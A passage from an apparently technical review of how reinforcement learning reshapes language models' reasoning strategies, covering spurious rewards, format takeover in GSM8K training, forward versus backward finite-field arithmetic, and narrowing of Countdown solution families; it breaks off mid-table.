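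The model learned to solve the hard graphs with an ordinary 0/1 reward when training included an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each. It had never solved a hard graph before. When the easier graphs instead had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then gave its final answer, even on the hard graphs. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. Both strategies worked on the easy graphs but failed on the hard ones.

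Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu explain why intermediate successes help so much. Suppose an answer has N tokens, with k choices for each. A model with no useful knowledge guesses the whole answer correctly with probability 1/k^N. If only complete answers are rewarded, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with N. If a checker reports after each token whether the answer is still correct, the number grows only in proportion to N · k. With ten choices and ten tokens, these figures are ten billion and a hundred, leaving out other factors. The smaller figure requires a perfect checker for every step, which few real tasks have.

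Reinforcement learning can therefore produce an answer that the base model almost never gives, as long as each step towards that answer is likely enough and the reward favours taking it.

### The coverage principle

Clay and colleagues see their experiments with 0/1 rewards as support for the coverage principle, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Coverage Principle*. It states that learning to predict the next token also tends to produce a model that gives good answers enough probability for sampling to find them. Chen and colleagues measure this with a coverage profile:

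Cov_N = P[ π_data(y|x) / π(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here π_data is the distribution of answers in the pretraining data, π is the model, and the answer y is drawn from π_data. Cov_N is the probability that an answer from the data is at least N times rarer in the model, so a small value means good coverage. For example, an answer with probability 20% in the data and 0.1% in the model is 200 times rarer in the model, so it counts as poorly covered for N = 100 but not for N = 500.

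Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a fixed model and keeps the best. For GRPO, they state only that some form of coverage is thought necessary. In the graph experiment, the model became able during training to reach answers it could not reach at the start.

Coverage can also get worse while the usual measure of pretraining, how well the model predicts text on average, keeps improving. This sometimes happened in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments. A model can get better at predicting typical answers while giving less probability to rare good ones, so the base model that predicts text better on average is not always the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

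### Random and wrong rewards

A strategy that is already common can become more common even when the reward is unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 49.4% before training. The table shows the gains after 300 steps.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
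|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and answers in words 28.0%. With random rewards, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6%. With the other rewards, the share reached about 90% within 15 steps.

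If each method's accuracy had stayed the same, the switch to code under random rewards would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, producing about half of the observed gain. Shao and colleagues also tracked individual problems and found that, averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

With correct rewards, the model used code more often at first, then less often because training made it better at solving problems in words.

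### Why other models did not gain

Most other models either did not use code or used it badly. The last column of the table shows what happened, without any training, when Shao and colleagues made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in words | Overall accuracy with the Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% → 64.4% |
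| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% → 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% → 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% → 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% → 15.2% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy in words, the paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits its overall accuracy.)

Meta's Llama never used code in this test, so random rewards could not make a useful coding habit more common. OLMo2-7B-SFT, from the Allen Institute for AI, almost always used code, but its code was poor.

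The forced Python opening supports the claim that code improved the results of the mathematics models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of code. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 19 points, although that model already used code in 92% of its answers, so it must have changed more than how often the model used code.

Training can also favor a rarer strategy over a more common one, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B. With correct rewards, the model used less code, and switches from code to words accounted for 94% of its improvement, averaged over the rewards that changed its method. Answers in words made up 8% of the total at the start, but they were more accurate, and a group of eight answers would include at least one in words about half the time. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards also reduced this model's use of code on logic puzzles, while random rewards and rewards for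 format had no significant effect.

### How random rewards can favor common behavior

Random rewards don't favor any answer, so their pushes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each batch of rollouts can change the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, that batch can only push it back.

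For most tokens, the limit on how much their probability can rise and the limit on how much it can fall have opposite effects. But a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, because it would exceed 100%. Only the limit on falling can affect such a token, so it tends to become even more common. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already does most of the time, whether or not it is useful.

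To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. None of the runs without clipping reproduced the rise in code, and accuracy did not reliably improve. Results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance, as one would expect from drift.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations for the gains, including clipping and the model having seen the test problems during pretraining, and leaves the question open. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results also support the second explanation. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' pretraining, the rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5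 points.

Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, so memorised answers can't explain everything. But it stopped using code when they reworded the problems. It may have memorised a way of solving familiar kinds of problems as well as some of the answers.

The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) found that clipping under random rewards makes a model more certain of its answers, but that greater certainty alone doesn't improve accuracy. The paper also argues that its training problems were absent from Qwen's pretraining data. That doesn't rule out the main concern, which is that Qwen memorised the test problems.

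*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the test's chat format probably lowered the model's score before training. Part of the gain may come from the model getting used to that format.

### The range of prompts matters

Clay and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment with different prompts. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics problems improved its accuracy in mathematics. Training it on 10,000 prompts from general conversations hardly changed its accuracy on one mathematics benchmark and lowered its accuracy on another.

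They also trained OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics. When trained on 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instruction following, its answers became more random, and its scores on all three benchmarks collapsed after about 400 steps. When trained on 100 mathematics problems, its answers became slightly more predictable, but its score on school arithmetic fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points.

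Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow range of prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do there, which can help or harm depending on whether that tendency is good. However, the narrow set had a hundred times fewer prompts, so each one was repeated more often during training. Shao and colleagues obtained similar gains for Qwen with a much larger set of mathematics problems, which suggests that the subject of the prompts matters more than their number.

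*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested how much of a prompt is needed. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed greatly depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction alone can bring out mathematical habits, which random updates may then strengthen.

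### Teaching Llama the habits first

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why Qwen-2.5-3B improves much more than Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per prompt, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

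Before training, Qwen already showed more of four habits that help with search:

- checking intermediate results (verification)
- giving up an approach that isn't working (backtracking)
- dividing the problem into smaller goals
- working backwards from the target

Llama rarely used any of them, and checking and backtracking remained rare throughout its training. In Qwen, both became more common as accuracy rose. Later, Qwen often stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one solution after another.

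To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, demonstrated particular habits. When these examples included backtracking, Llama improved substantially during reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded the original Qwen model. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits.

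Llama improved just as much after learning from solutions that demonstrated the habits but ended in wrong answers. These examples made a way of searching more likely, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it when it led to a correct answer. So a strategy's starting probability can matter more than how often it succeeds at first.

Whether a habit persisted depended on its own usefulness and on which other habits the model had learned. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while working backwards and setting smaller goals became less common. But each of these last two persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking.

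Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits, and its later improvement matched Qwen's. This result makes it less likely that the effect depended on having seen Countdown solutions in advance. The experiments support the claim that the habits helped Llama get much further within 250 steps. Gandhi and colleagues describe the habits as necessary for improvement, which is too strong because Llama reached 30% almost without them.

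## One format takes over, or each problem gets its own method

When Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama to backtrack, they could not see everything else it had learned in pretraining. Two other experiments give researchers more control over which strategies a model knows. In one, the model comes to use a single format for almost every answer, while in the other it keeps two methods and learns which problems each one suits.

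### Three recognisable formats

Zhao and colleagues pretrained their own models from scratch on public data, so they knew every solution format the models had read. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Their pretraining data combined general mathematical documents with up to three sets of solved problems, each in a format that a text search can recognise:

| Dataset | Solved problems | Format of the solutions |
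|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags, then the answer |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary words, ending with the answer in a box |

The researchers counted any answer without recognisable code as an answer in words, so that category may also include garbled answers.

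They then trained the models with PPO on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each model went through the questions ten times, giving eight answers to each one, with a reward of 0 or 1 for each answer. When an answer was written as code, they ran the code to check it, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic itself, unlike Qwen2.5-Math in the experiments with random rewards.

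### Takeover in one pass

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM code by the end of its first pass through the questions. Its accuracy also rose fastest during that pass. The model had generated only eight rollouts per question by then, so the preference for TinyGSM must have carried over from one question to the next.

By the end of training, the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers had risen by about five percentage points, while pass@64 had fallen slightly. So, at least on these questions, the other formats had added little beyond what 64 attempts in TinyGSM code could achieve.

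When Zhao and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.01, TinyGSM still dominated, but some answers in words remained. Pass@1 ended at about the same level as with the weaker penalty, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those with the weaker one. With GRPO, however, TinyGSM took over even under the stronger penalty. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is because their software subtracts the penalty from the reward in PPO but adds it to the loss in GRPO.

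The optimum of the penalised objective, described earlier, suggests why a tenfold change in β could matter. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) applies it to reasoning patterns that each have a fixed probability of success, which replaces the reward in the formula. If one format succeeds one percentage point more often than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, at β = 0.001. At β = 0.01, the factor is only 2.7. A ten-point lead is enough for a near-total takeover even with the stronger penalty of β = 0.01.

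Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration. In each round, they sampled 64 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the original base model on them. They then sampled the next round's solutions from the fine-tuned model. After three rounds, the model had shifted only mildly towards TinyGSM and was less accurate than after PPO. When both methods started from a model with extra TinyGSM data, expert iteration stayed below 45% accuracy while PPO reached almost 60%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that restarting from the base model in every round slows the shift, which could help preserve variety.

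### Two base models, two winners

The most informative comparison is between two 150-million-parameter models trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 but not OpenMathInstruct2. The only planned difference between them was the number of training passes over OpenMathInstruct1.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 4 | 8 |
| Answers before reinforcement learning | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | Similar shares |
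| More accurate format at the start | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| Format that took over | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| Accuracy after training | Higher | Lower, with a further decline near the end |

The first run shows that the most common format doesn't always win, and the second shows that the most accurate one doesn't either. Across the 150-million-parameter models, starting accuracy predicted the winner better than frequency did, and the format that started out most accurate won in most runs.

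The amount of pretraining data in each format poorly predicted even the formats' shares before reinforcement learning. The first model was trained on 12.3 million TinyGSM solutions and, counting repeats, about 7.2 million from OpenMathInstruct1, yet it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format more than twice as often. Doubling the number of passes over OpenMathInstruct1 hardly changed how often the model initially used that format, but it changed which format took over during reinforcement learning.

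The first run fits a simple account in which accuracy determines which format takes over and frequency affects only how long that takes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small transformer that must find the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. The model is pretrained on long answers, which update a running result after each bit, and short answers, which state only the final result. After pretraining, its long answers are nearly always right, but its short ones are guesses and are right half the time.

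Tsilivis and colleagues analyse training with STaR, which keeps only the model's correct answers. A long answer is twice as likely to be kept as a short one, so the odds of a long answer double in every round. If a quarter of the answers are long at first, that share rises to 40%, 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over five rounds. In experiments with strings of 50 bits, models that had been guessing reached 100% accuracy soon after reinforcement learning began.

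Tsilivis and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions, only 5% of which included reasoning. During reinforcement learning, its answers became longer, and it soon matched a model fine-tuned entirely on solutions with reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues' second run doesn't fit the theory by Chen, Li and Zou, in which each pattern has a fixed success rate and its own adjustable score. With only two patterns, the model's overall accuracy is an average of their success rates, so it is always higher than the lower rate. The worse pattern therefore becomes less common from the start, however common it was initially.

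A third group of answers can change the early dynamics. If the remaining 10% of the second model's answers always failed, they would lower the average success rate, and both formats might then beat it. With starting shares of 62% and 28%, the plain softmax gradient would favor the more common format at first only if the rarer format's success rate were less than about 9% higher in relative terms, such as 43% against 40%. Even then, the rarer format would eventually win. By contrast, OpenMathInstruct1 took over and accuracy fell, which suggests that assuming a fixed success rate for each format is too simple.

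When Zhao and colleagues repeated both runs with GRPO, the same two formats took over and the second model's accuracy again collapsed. The cause is therefore probably in the base models rather than in which answers happened to be sampled. An early lead can also disappear abruptly. In another GRPO run, the model seemed about to settle on words but suddenly switched to TinyGSM. Its accuracy dropped during the switch and then recovered.

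### Larger models settle on other formats

The 1-billion-parameter models settled on different formats from the small ones, even with the same pretraining data:

| Datasets in pretraining | 150 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All three | TinyGSM | Words |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM | Words |
| TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |

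In the larger model trained on all three datasets, words were the least common format before reinforcement learning, and they were less accurate than TinyGSM code. Neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy would have predicted that words would take over. The larger model still ended up more accurate than the small one.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to solve problems in words, while a small one relies on simpler code. That could explain the result if answers in words improved more with training, because a format's eventual accuracy would then matter more than its starting accuracy. Accuracy can improve within a single format, since a small model trained only on TinyGSM, with no other format to switch to, still became more accurate during reinforcement learning.

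Another possible explanation is that the reported accuracies differ from the success rates that drove training. The researchers measured accuracy on GSM8K's test questions, but the model earned its rewards on the training questions. OpenMathInstruct1 was built from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, and the second small model had trained on it eight times, so it may have memorised solutions to questions it later practised on. The format could then have earned more reward in training while doing worse on the test, and accuracy on new questions would have fallen as it took over. OpenMathInstruct2 also draws on GSM8K's training questions, and larger models usually memorise more, so memorisation might also have helped words become the dominant format in the larger models. Measuring each format's success on the training questions before reinforcement learning would test this idea.

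### Two methods for the same arithmetic

Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed a task in which the best method depends on the problem. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already do some mathematics. To make that ability less useful, they used arithmetic in a finite field and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, redefined in each problem.

The field has eleven elements, the numbers 0 to 10. After each addition or multiplication, only the remainder on division by 11 counts. For example, 8 × 4 is 32, which leaves a remainder of 10. Dividing by 4 means multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

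In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of steps and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the steps and the result and has to find the starting number. Forward reasoning goes through the steps in the given order, and backward reasoning undoes them from the last to the first. Both methods can solve both kinds of problem:

| Problem | Forward reasoning | Backward reasoning |
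|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation:** start with 5, add 3, multiply by 4 | 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32, which is 10 | Call the result y. Undoing the steps gives 3y − 3 = 5, so 3y = 8 and y = 10 |
| **Inversion:** start with x, add 3, multiply by 4, get 10 | The steps give 4x + 12, which is 4x + 1. So 4x + 1 = 10, 4x = 9 and x = 5 | 10 × 3 = 30, which is 8, and 8 − 3 = 5 |

Forward reasoning on an evaluation problem and backward reasoning on an inversion problem need only one simple calculation per step. The other two combinations require carrying an unknown through every step and solving an equation at the end.

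The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 worked problems with two to five steps. They trained one on only forward solutions, another on only backward solutions, and the third on a random mixture of the two, regardless of problem type. They then trained each version with GRPO, using groups of eight, on problems with six to nine steps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

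The table shows the percentage of longer problems that each version solved in a single attempt:

| Version and type of problem | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only, evaluation | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Forward only, inversion | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only, evaluation | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Backward only, inversion | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both methods, evaluation | 64.3 | 97.1 |
| Both methods, inversion | 27.1 | 94.1 |

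The versions with one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% overall, because they mastered one type of problem and made no progress on the other. The version with both methods reached 95.7%. Within about 40 steps, it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Runs with all three random seeds reached at least 95%, and the pattern was the same in a field with 13 elements.

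Both methods also survived when one type of problem was much more common than the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the training with 75% and then 90% evaluation problems. The share of forward solutions rose to match, and overall accuracy remained nearly perfect. The model was using forward reasoning where it worked, although the rising share alone could be mistaken for a sign that forward reasoning was taking over.

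### Choosing a method and carrying it out

Besides strategy selection, the matching of methods to problems, Krishnamurthy and colleagues identify strategy improvement, which means getting better at carrying out a method. They call selection the main cause of the gain in the version with both methods. The scores of the one-method versions give a rough way to check this, by estimating how well a model would do with each combination of choosing and executing:

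| | Picks a method at random | Always picks the suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Executes methods as before reinforcement learning | 40% | 68% |
| Executes methods as after reinforcement learning | 54% | 98% |

These estimates, which assume equal numbers of both problem types, suggest that neither change is enough without the other. Better execution adds 14 points if the model keeps picking at random and 30 if it picks well. Better selection adds 28 points with the original execution and 44 with the improved one. Selection has the larger effect by these estimates, but much of the gain comes from combining the two.

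The model also learned to choose between methods first, and it kept improving long after that learning was essentially complete. The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on problems with two to five steps, the version with both methods rose from 47% to 60% on the longer problems, mainly because it got better at choosing between them. The versions with one method got slightly worse. They had apparently learned nothing that helped with longer problems from training on problems no harder than those in the worked examples.

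Chen, Li and Zou found less improvement of this kind. On an easy version of Countdown, reinforcement learning made a model use its more successful patterns more often but hardly changed each pattern's success rate. They measured those rates by giving the model the beginning of a solution that followed a particular pattern and letting it finish. Their assumption of fixed success rates therefore suits some tasks, but it would be badly wrong for backward reasoning, whose success rate rose from 39% to 96% on inversion problems.

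No new method appeared in the arithmetic experiments, but *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a model can build new strategies from simpler procedures it learned in pretraining. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested problems in which the answer to one part is used in the next. A model that had seen two-part examples learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while one that had practised only the separate skills made no progress.

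### Why the two results differ

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the two tasks reward different things. A model can answer every GSM8K question in any of the three formats, so if one format works better on most questions, a shift towards it on one question usually helps on the next. In the arithmetic task, a method that works on one type of problem fails on most problems of the other type. A model that moves away from backward reasoning loses reward on inversion problems, and training then strongly reinforces the backward solutions it still produces for them.

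The model must also be able to tell the problems apart before choosing a method. This was easy in the arithmetic task because inversion problems state that the starting number is unknown.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of how a preference for a strategy spreads from one prompt to another. In this theory, each training problem supports the strategies that can solve it. On a new problem, this support counts in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are. The strategies with the most total support survive.

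When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, nine problems supported forward reasoning for every one that supported backward reasoning. With that mixture, the model uses backward reasoning on a new inversion problem only if the problem is, on average, more than nine times as similar to the inversion problems in training as to the evaluation problems. The model's success suggests that it represented the two types very differently. If the types had been harder to tell apart, forward reasoning might have taken over with the same mixture.

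The theory is less informative about GSM8K. If every format is valid on every question, all formats have equal support, and the theory makes the same predictions as for any equally correct strategies. With a very weak KL penalty, the formats keep their original proportions, and with no penalty, the most common one takes over. Neither prediction fits the run in which a format that started at 28% beat one that started at 62%. The difference in accuracy must matter too, but the theory leaves it out because it has each valid strategy eventually becoming fully reliable.

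### Different tasks do not always need different methods

Training on varied problems does not by itself preserve several methods. In *ARM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught models four formats, from a bare answer to long reasoning, then trained the models with GRPO on commonsense questions, school arithmetic and harder mathematics. Long reasoning took over within about ten training steps, even on commonsense questions.

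Further results show why accuracy alone gave the model little reason to keep the other formats. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a modified method that preserved all four, and then forced it to use each one. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Format | Commonsense questions | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 84.1 | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Short reasoning | 81.3 | 85.0 | 70.9 |
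| Code | 84.4 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| Long reasoning | 84.0 | 91.8 | 77.2 |

Long reasoning was clearly best on both sets of mathematics problems and almost tied for first on commonsense questions, so a model that always used it would lose almost no accuracy. It would waste computation on the commonsense questions, where long reasoning took an average of 259 tokens and a bare answer took 10, but the reward did not depend on length. The takeover therefore made sense given the reward, even though the researchers wanted the model to save computation on easy questions.

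The training algorithm can also help one format take over. *Thinkless* (2025) studies models that start each answer with a single token that selects short or long reasoning. With ordinary GRPO, the models soon settled on one mode. The paper attributes this to how GRPO divides credit. The selecting token is only one among hundreds or thousands, so it may get a weak and biased signal.

The arithmetic experiments offer a hint that one method can take over even when different problems need different methods. At the original learning rate, all four runs with both methods reached a reward of at least 96%. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the rate fivefold in a check of the training settings, three of the four runs ended at only 51% to 54%, about what a model with one method achieves. A model that commits too quickly to forward reasoning would get stuck at roughly this level, much as large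 steps made learners settle on a worse arm in the bandit problems. But we don't know which methods the failed runs used, so we can't rule out another kind of training failure.

Ray interference could make such a commitment more likely. Before reinforcement learning, the suitable method led by about 85 points on evaluation problems but only 28 on inversion problems. In the earlier two-skill model with a shared preference, this difference would at first push training towards forward reasoning on both types. At the original learning rate, however, rewards rose on both types throughout training, so either the language model shared little between the two choices, or any interference was too weak to matter.

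### Between takeover and matching

Training on ordinary problems can produce something in between. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after, using a language model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, but all 16 answers after training used the same one.

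About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In some of these cases, training may have made a rare method more common rather than introduced a new one. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

Some practical tasks do benefit from several methods. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied optimisation problems such as planning delivery routes. A model can pass these problems to a general-purpose solver, write an exact algorithm for the specific problem, or search for a good solution using rules of thumb. When the researchers told a strong model which approach to use, each approach solved some problems that the others did not.

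Zhang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model without telling it which approach suited which problem. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.9% to 42.6% with an ordinary reward, and to 45.6% when correct answers also earned a bonus for variety. With the bonus, the share of answers that used rules of thumb grew steadily. But the bonus rewarded uncommon approaches to the same problem, so this growth doesn't prove that the model was matching approaches to problems.

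### What a direct test would vary

The GSM8K and arithmetic experiments differ in too many ways to be sure that the task explains the result. Zhao and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch and mostly used PPO, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model and used GRPO. The KL penalty was also fifty times stronger in the arithmetic experiments, with β = 0.05. With that penalty, by Chen, Li and Zou's formula, a format with a five-point lead on GSM8K would multiply its odds by only 2.7, so it might not take over. Backward reasoning led by 28 points on inversion problems, which would still multiply its odds by about 280.

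A direct test would keep the model and training method fixed and vary how much the best approach differs between problems. Researchers could fine-tune one model on both forward and backward solutions, then train copies of it on sets with 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% inversion problems. If the task explains the difference, forward reasoning should take over completely when there are no inversion problems, and backward reasoning should survive when there are enough of them. If model size, pretraining or the algorithm explains it, changing the mixture should matter much less.

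The test should also vary how easily the model can recognise the type of problem, for example by revealing it only at the end of a long prompt. Separate runs could vary the difference in accuracy between the methods and the starting share of each method, which was always one half in the arithmetic experiments. Each run would be repeated with several random seeds.

At regular intervals, the researchers should force the model to use each method on each type of problem, to see whether neglected methods still work and how much reward they would earn. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts that skills unused in training may remain largely recoverable. To test this, researchers could switch the copy trained only on evaluation problems to inversion problems and measure how long backward reasoning takes to return.

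## Countdown: which opening moves disappear

To find out whether a neglected method still works, researchers have to make the model use it. Zhou and Li did this with the number puzzle Countdown, where they could also list every possible solution.

### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

A valid Countdown solution reaches the target by using every given number exactly once, with any mix of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses. For example, three ways to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 are:

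- 4 × 7 + 5 − 9
- 4 × 9 − 7 − 5
- (9 − 5) × 7 − 4

Four numbers have 24 possible orders, each of the three gaps between them can hold one of four operators, and there are five ways to place the parentheses. That gives 24 × 4³ × 5 = 7,680 expressions, few enough for a computer to check them all. Zhou and Li wrote two separate solvers, which agreed on the full list of solutions for each of the 500 puzzles they compared.

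They then grouped the solutions into families by first number and first operator. The first two solutions above belong to the family "4 ×" and the third to "9 −". A family fixes only the opening move. The 150 test puzzles averaged 2.5 families each.

The main experiment followed a public recipe called TinyZero and trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO for 276 steps, with one answer per puzzle in each batch and no KL penalty. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual Countdown reward as 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. Zhou and Li also tested public checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The test used 135 puzzles that were not in that run's training data.

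### Training widens the range of solutions, then narrows it

The table follows the PPO run. Solution coverage is again the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear in 320 samples.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
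| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage, pass@1 and pass@256 all improve for the first 50 steps. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had the required format, so much of this early widening probably comes from learning the format. After step 50, coverage and pass@256 fall while pass@1 keeps rising for about another hundred steps. Coverage ends close to where it started, and pass@256 ends above the base model's but far below its peak. Comparing only the first and last models would hide most of the narrowing.

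(The paper's text describes a more than fiftyfold rise in pass@1 between steps 50 and 275. The figures in its table, 0.051 and 0.285, amount to less than a sixfold rise.)

The GRPO model narrowed too. Between steps 25 and 450, its pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429, but its coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268 and its pass@256 fell from 0.750 to 0.621. On a separate set of 300 puzzles, coverage changed little up to step 100, fell from 0.385 to 0.279 by step 200, and then nearly levelled off.

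In the PPO run, coverage fell because the model stopped solving some puzzles and found fewer solutions to those it still solved. At step 50, it solved 91 of the 150 puzzles at least once in 320 attempts. By step 275, it solved only 58 of those and no new ones, and average coverage on the 58 had fallen from 0.564 to 0.286. These figures imply that the 33 puzzles it stopped solving account for just over half of the total fall.

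The 33 lost puzzles remained unsolved even with 2,048 attempts each. But in the 320-attempt test, the final model never gave a readable answer to any of them. It may have been cut off while still searching, because the test stopped answers at 256 tokens, while training had allowed 1,024. The shorter limit can't explain the narrowing in the GRPO model, which had 1,024 tokens in the test and used the right format in 94% of its late answers.

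### Starting a solution and finishing it

A model can lose a family of solutions in two ways: it can stop using the opening, or it can get worse at the calculation that follows. Zhou and Li separate the two by writing

P(solve through family b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly after starting with b)

How often a model solves a puzzle with a given opening depends on access, which is how often it tries the opening, and execution, which is how often it then succeeds. A model that starts with "4 ×" in 2% of attempts and succeeds in half of those solves the puzzle this way in 1% of all attempts. So does a model that starts with "4 ×" in half of its attempts and succeeds in 2% of those. To improve, the first model only needs to use the opening more often, but the second has to learn the calculation.

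The loss was greatest in the tokens before the first operator. Across 1,530 valid solutions generated by the solver, these tokens lost an average of 4.50 nats (units of natural logarithm) between steps 25 and 275, making each about 90 times less likely. Later tokens lost 0.28 nats, making each about a quarter less likely. In the GRPO model, the losses were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

The contrast is smaller for whole solutions, because more tokens come after the opening than before it. In the PPO run, the average solution lost 8.5 nats before the first operator and 3.1 after it, so the opening accounts for about three quarters of the total loss. Part of the loss in the opening could come from a change in how the model phrases it, so it is important to test what happens after the model is given an opening.

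### Supplying the opening

For each puzzle, Zhou and Li chose up to two families, taking those with the most solutions first. They wrote the beginning of an answer, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", and let the model continue. The table shows how often it reached a valid solution in the chosen family.

| Text supplied | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|
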